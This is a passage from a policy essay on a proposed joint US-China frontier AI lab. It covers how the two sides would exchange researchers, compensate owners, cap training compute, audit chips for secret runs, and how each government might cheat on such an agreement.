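Both sides would need to agree on the researchers by name. Otherwise, either lab could send its least valuable researchers. Each side could, for example, propose 80 volunteers and let the other choose 50 of them. The project would have to let researchers bring their families and resign without punishment, and someone from the other side should interview them in private. These terms would limit Beijing's ability to order people to take part, but unwilling researchers would be of little use to either government.

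Owners on both sides should also be paid. American owners would probably insist on it, and paying DeepSeek's investors would reassure other Chinese founders. At the companies' 2026 valuations, buying a tenth of Anthropic would cost about 13 times as much as buying a tenth of DeepSeek. Paying a licence fee and compensation for lost staff would be much cheaper than buying stakes, and would leave ownership unchanged.

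Putnam adds that benefits help most when they go to people whose support is in doubt. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators before the vote on the Panama Canal treaty. A data centre in an undecided senator's state might do more for a joint lab than a larger payment to a company that already supported it. In China, the equivalent might be giving the commerce ministry a role or letting Tencent sell the joint model.

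To ban comparable work outside the project, both governments would rely on blocking powers they have already used against AI companies. Beijing could impose its ban faster, while Washington would probably need a law to make its ban last. Both bans should therefore start on the same day, after Congress has voted. They should also come late in the exchange, because Beijing has shown more interest in sharing technology than in accepting limits on its own technology.

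The ban would need a clear limit, such as a maximum number of computing operations for any training run. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector could tell whether a lab had exceeded it. The limit would also have to fall over time. Epoch AI researchers and their co-authors estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, in two years a lab could match today's largest permitted model with an eighth of the compute.

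*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how auditors could look for secret training runs. They would get regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. They could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing, which could make the checks easier for both countries to accept. Inspectors could also visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

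### How either side could still cheat

Either government could run a hidden lab alongside the joint one. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint lab staying ahead of any secret rival, but a hidden lab could use everything the joint lab discovered and add its own improvements. It might need far fewer chips to move ahead, because it could skip the experiments that failed in Singapore.

Americans tend to worry more about China hiding AI work, since Beijing can keep more secret. But Washington has more chips to hide. By Parrack's figures, 5% of America's compute would equal 45% of China's. Beijing could reasonably ask for stricter inspections of American data centres, even though journalists and employees would be more likely to expose a secret American lab.

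Satellites can't settle the matter, because Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger could be off by tens of thousands of H100-equivalents and the images don't show what the chips are doing. Belfield's challenges would help only with chips the auditors knew about. Inspections could probably catch a hidden lab the size of Horinger, but they might miss one that used a few thousand chips in ordinary data centres.

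Either lab could also contribute a second-rate team. The Americans could use DeepSeek's published papers to identify its best researchers, although some have left and the newest may not have published yet. American labs publish less about their methods, so Beijing would find it harder to judge the people it was offered. Having a team repeat an old training run would show whether it knew how the original worked, but a competent team could pass that test even if its most inventive colleagues had stayed at home.

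The project could discourage this kind of cheating by replacing people regularly and tying pay to the joint model's results. Even so, both governments would probably hold back some of their best researchers. Negotiators might do better to let each country name a small team that stays at home, under inspection, than to demand a complete transfer that neither side could verify.

The exchange might also be too slow. A six-month first stage would use up most of the lead that Wang attributes to the American labs, and its models would be old by the end. Shorter stages would keep the material current but leave less time to detect cheating. A government that expected AI to become decisive within two years might refuse to spend the first six months retraining old models. The two countries could save time by running the first stage now, as a small research project, before agreeing on anything larger.
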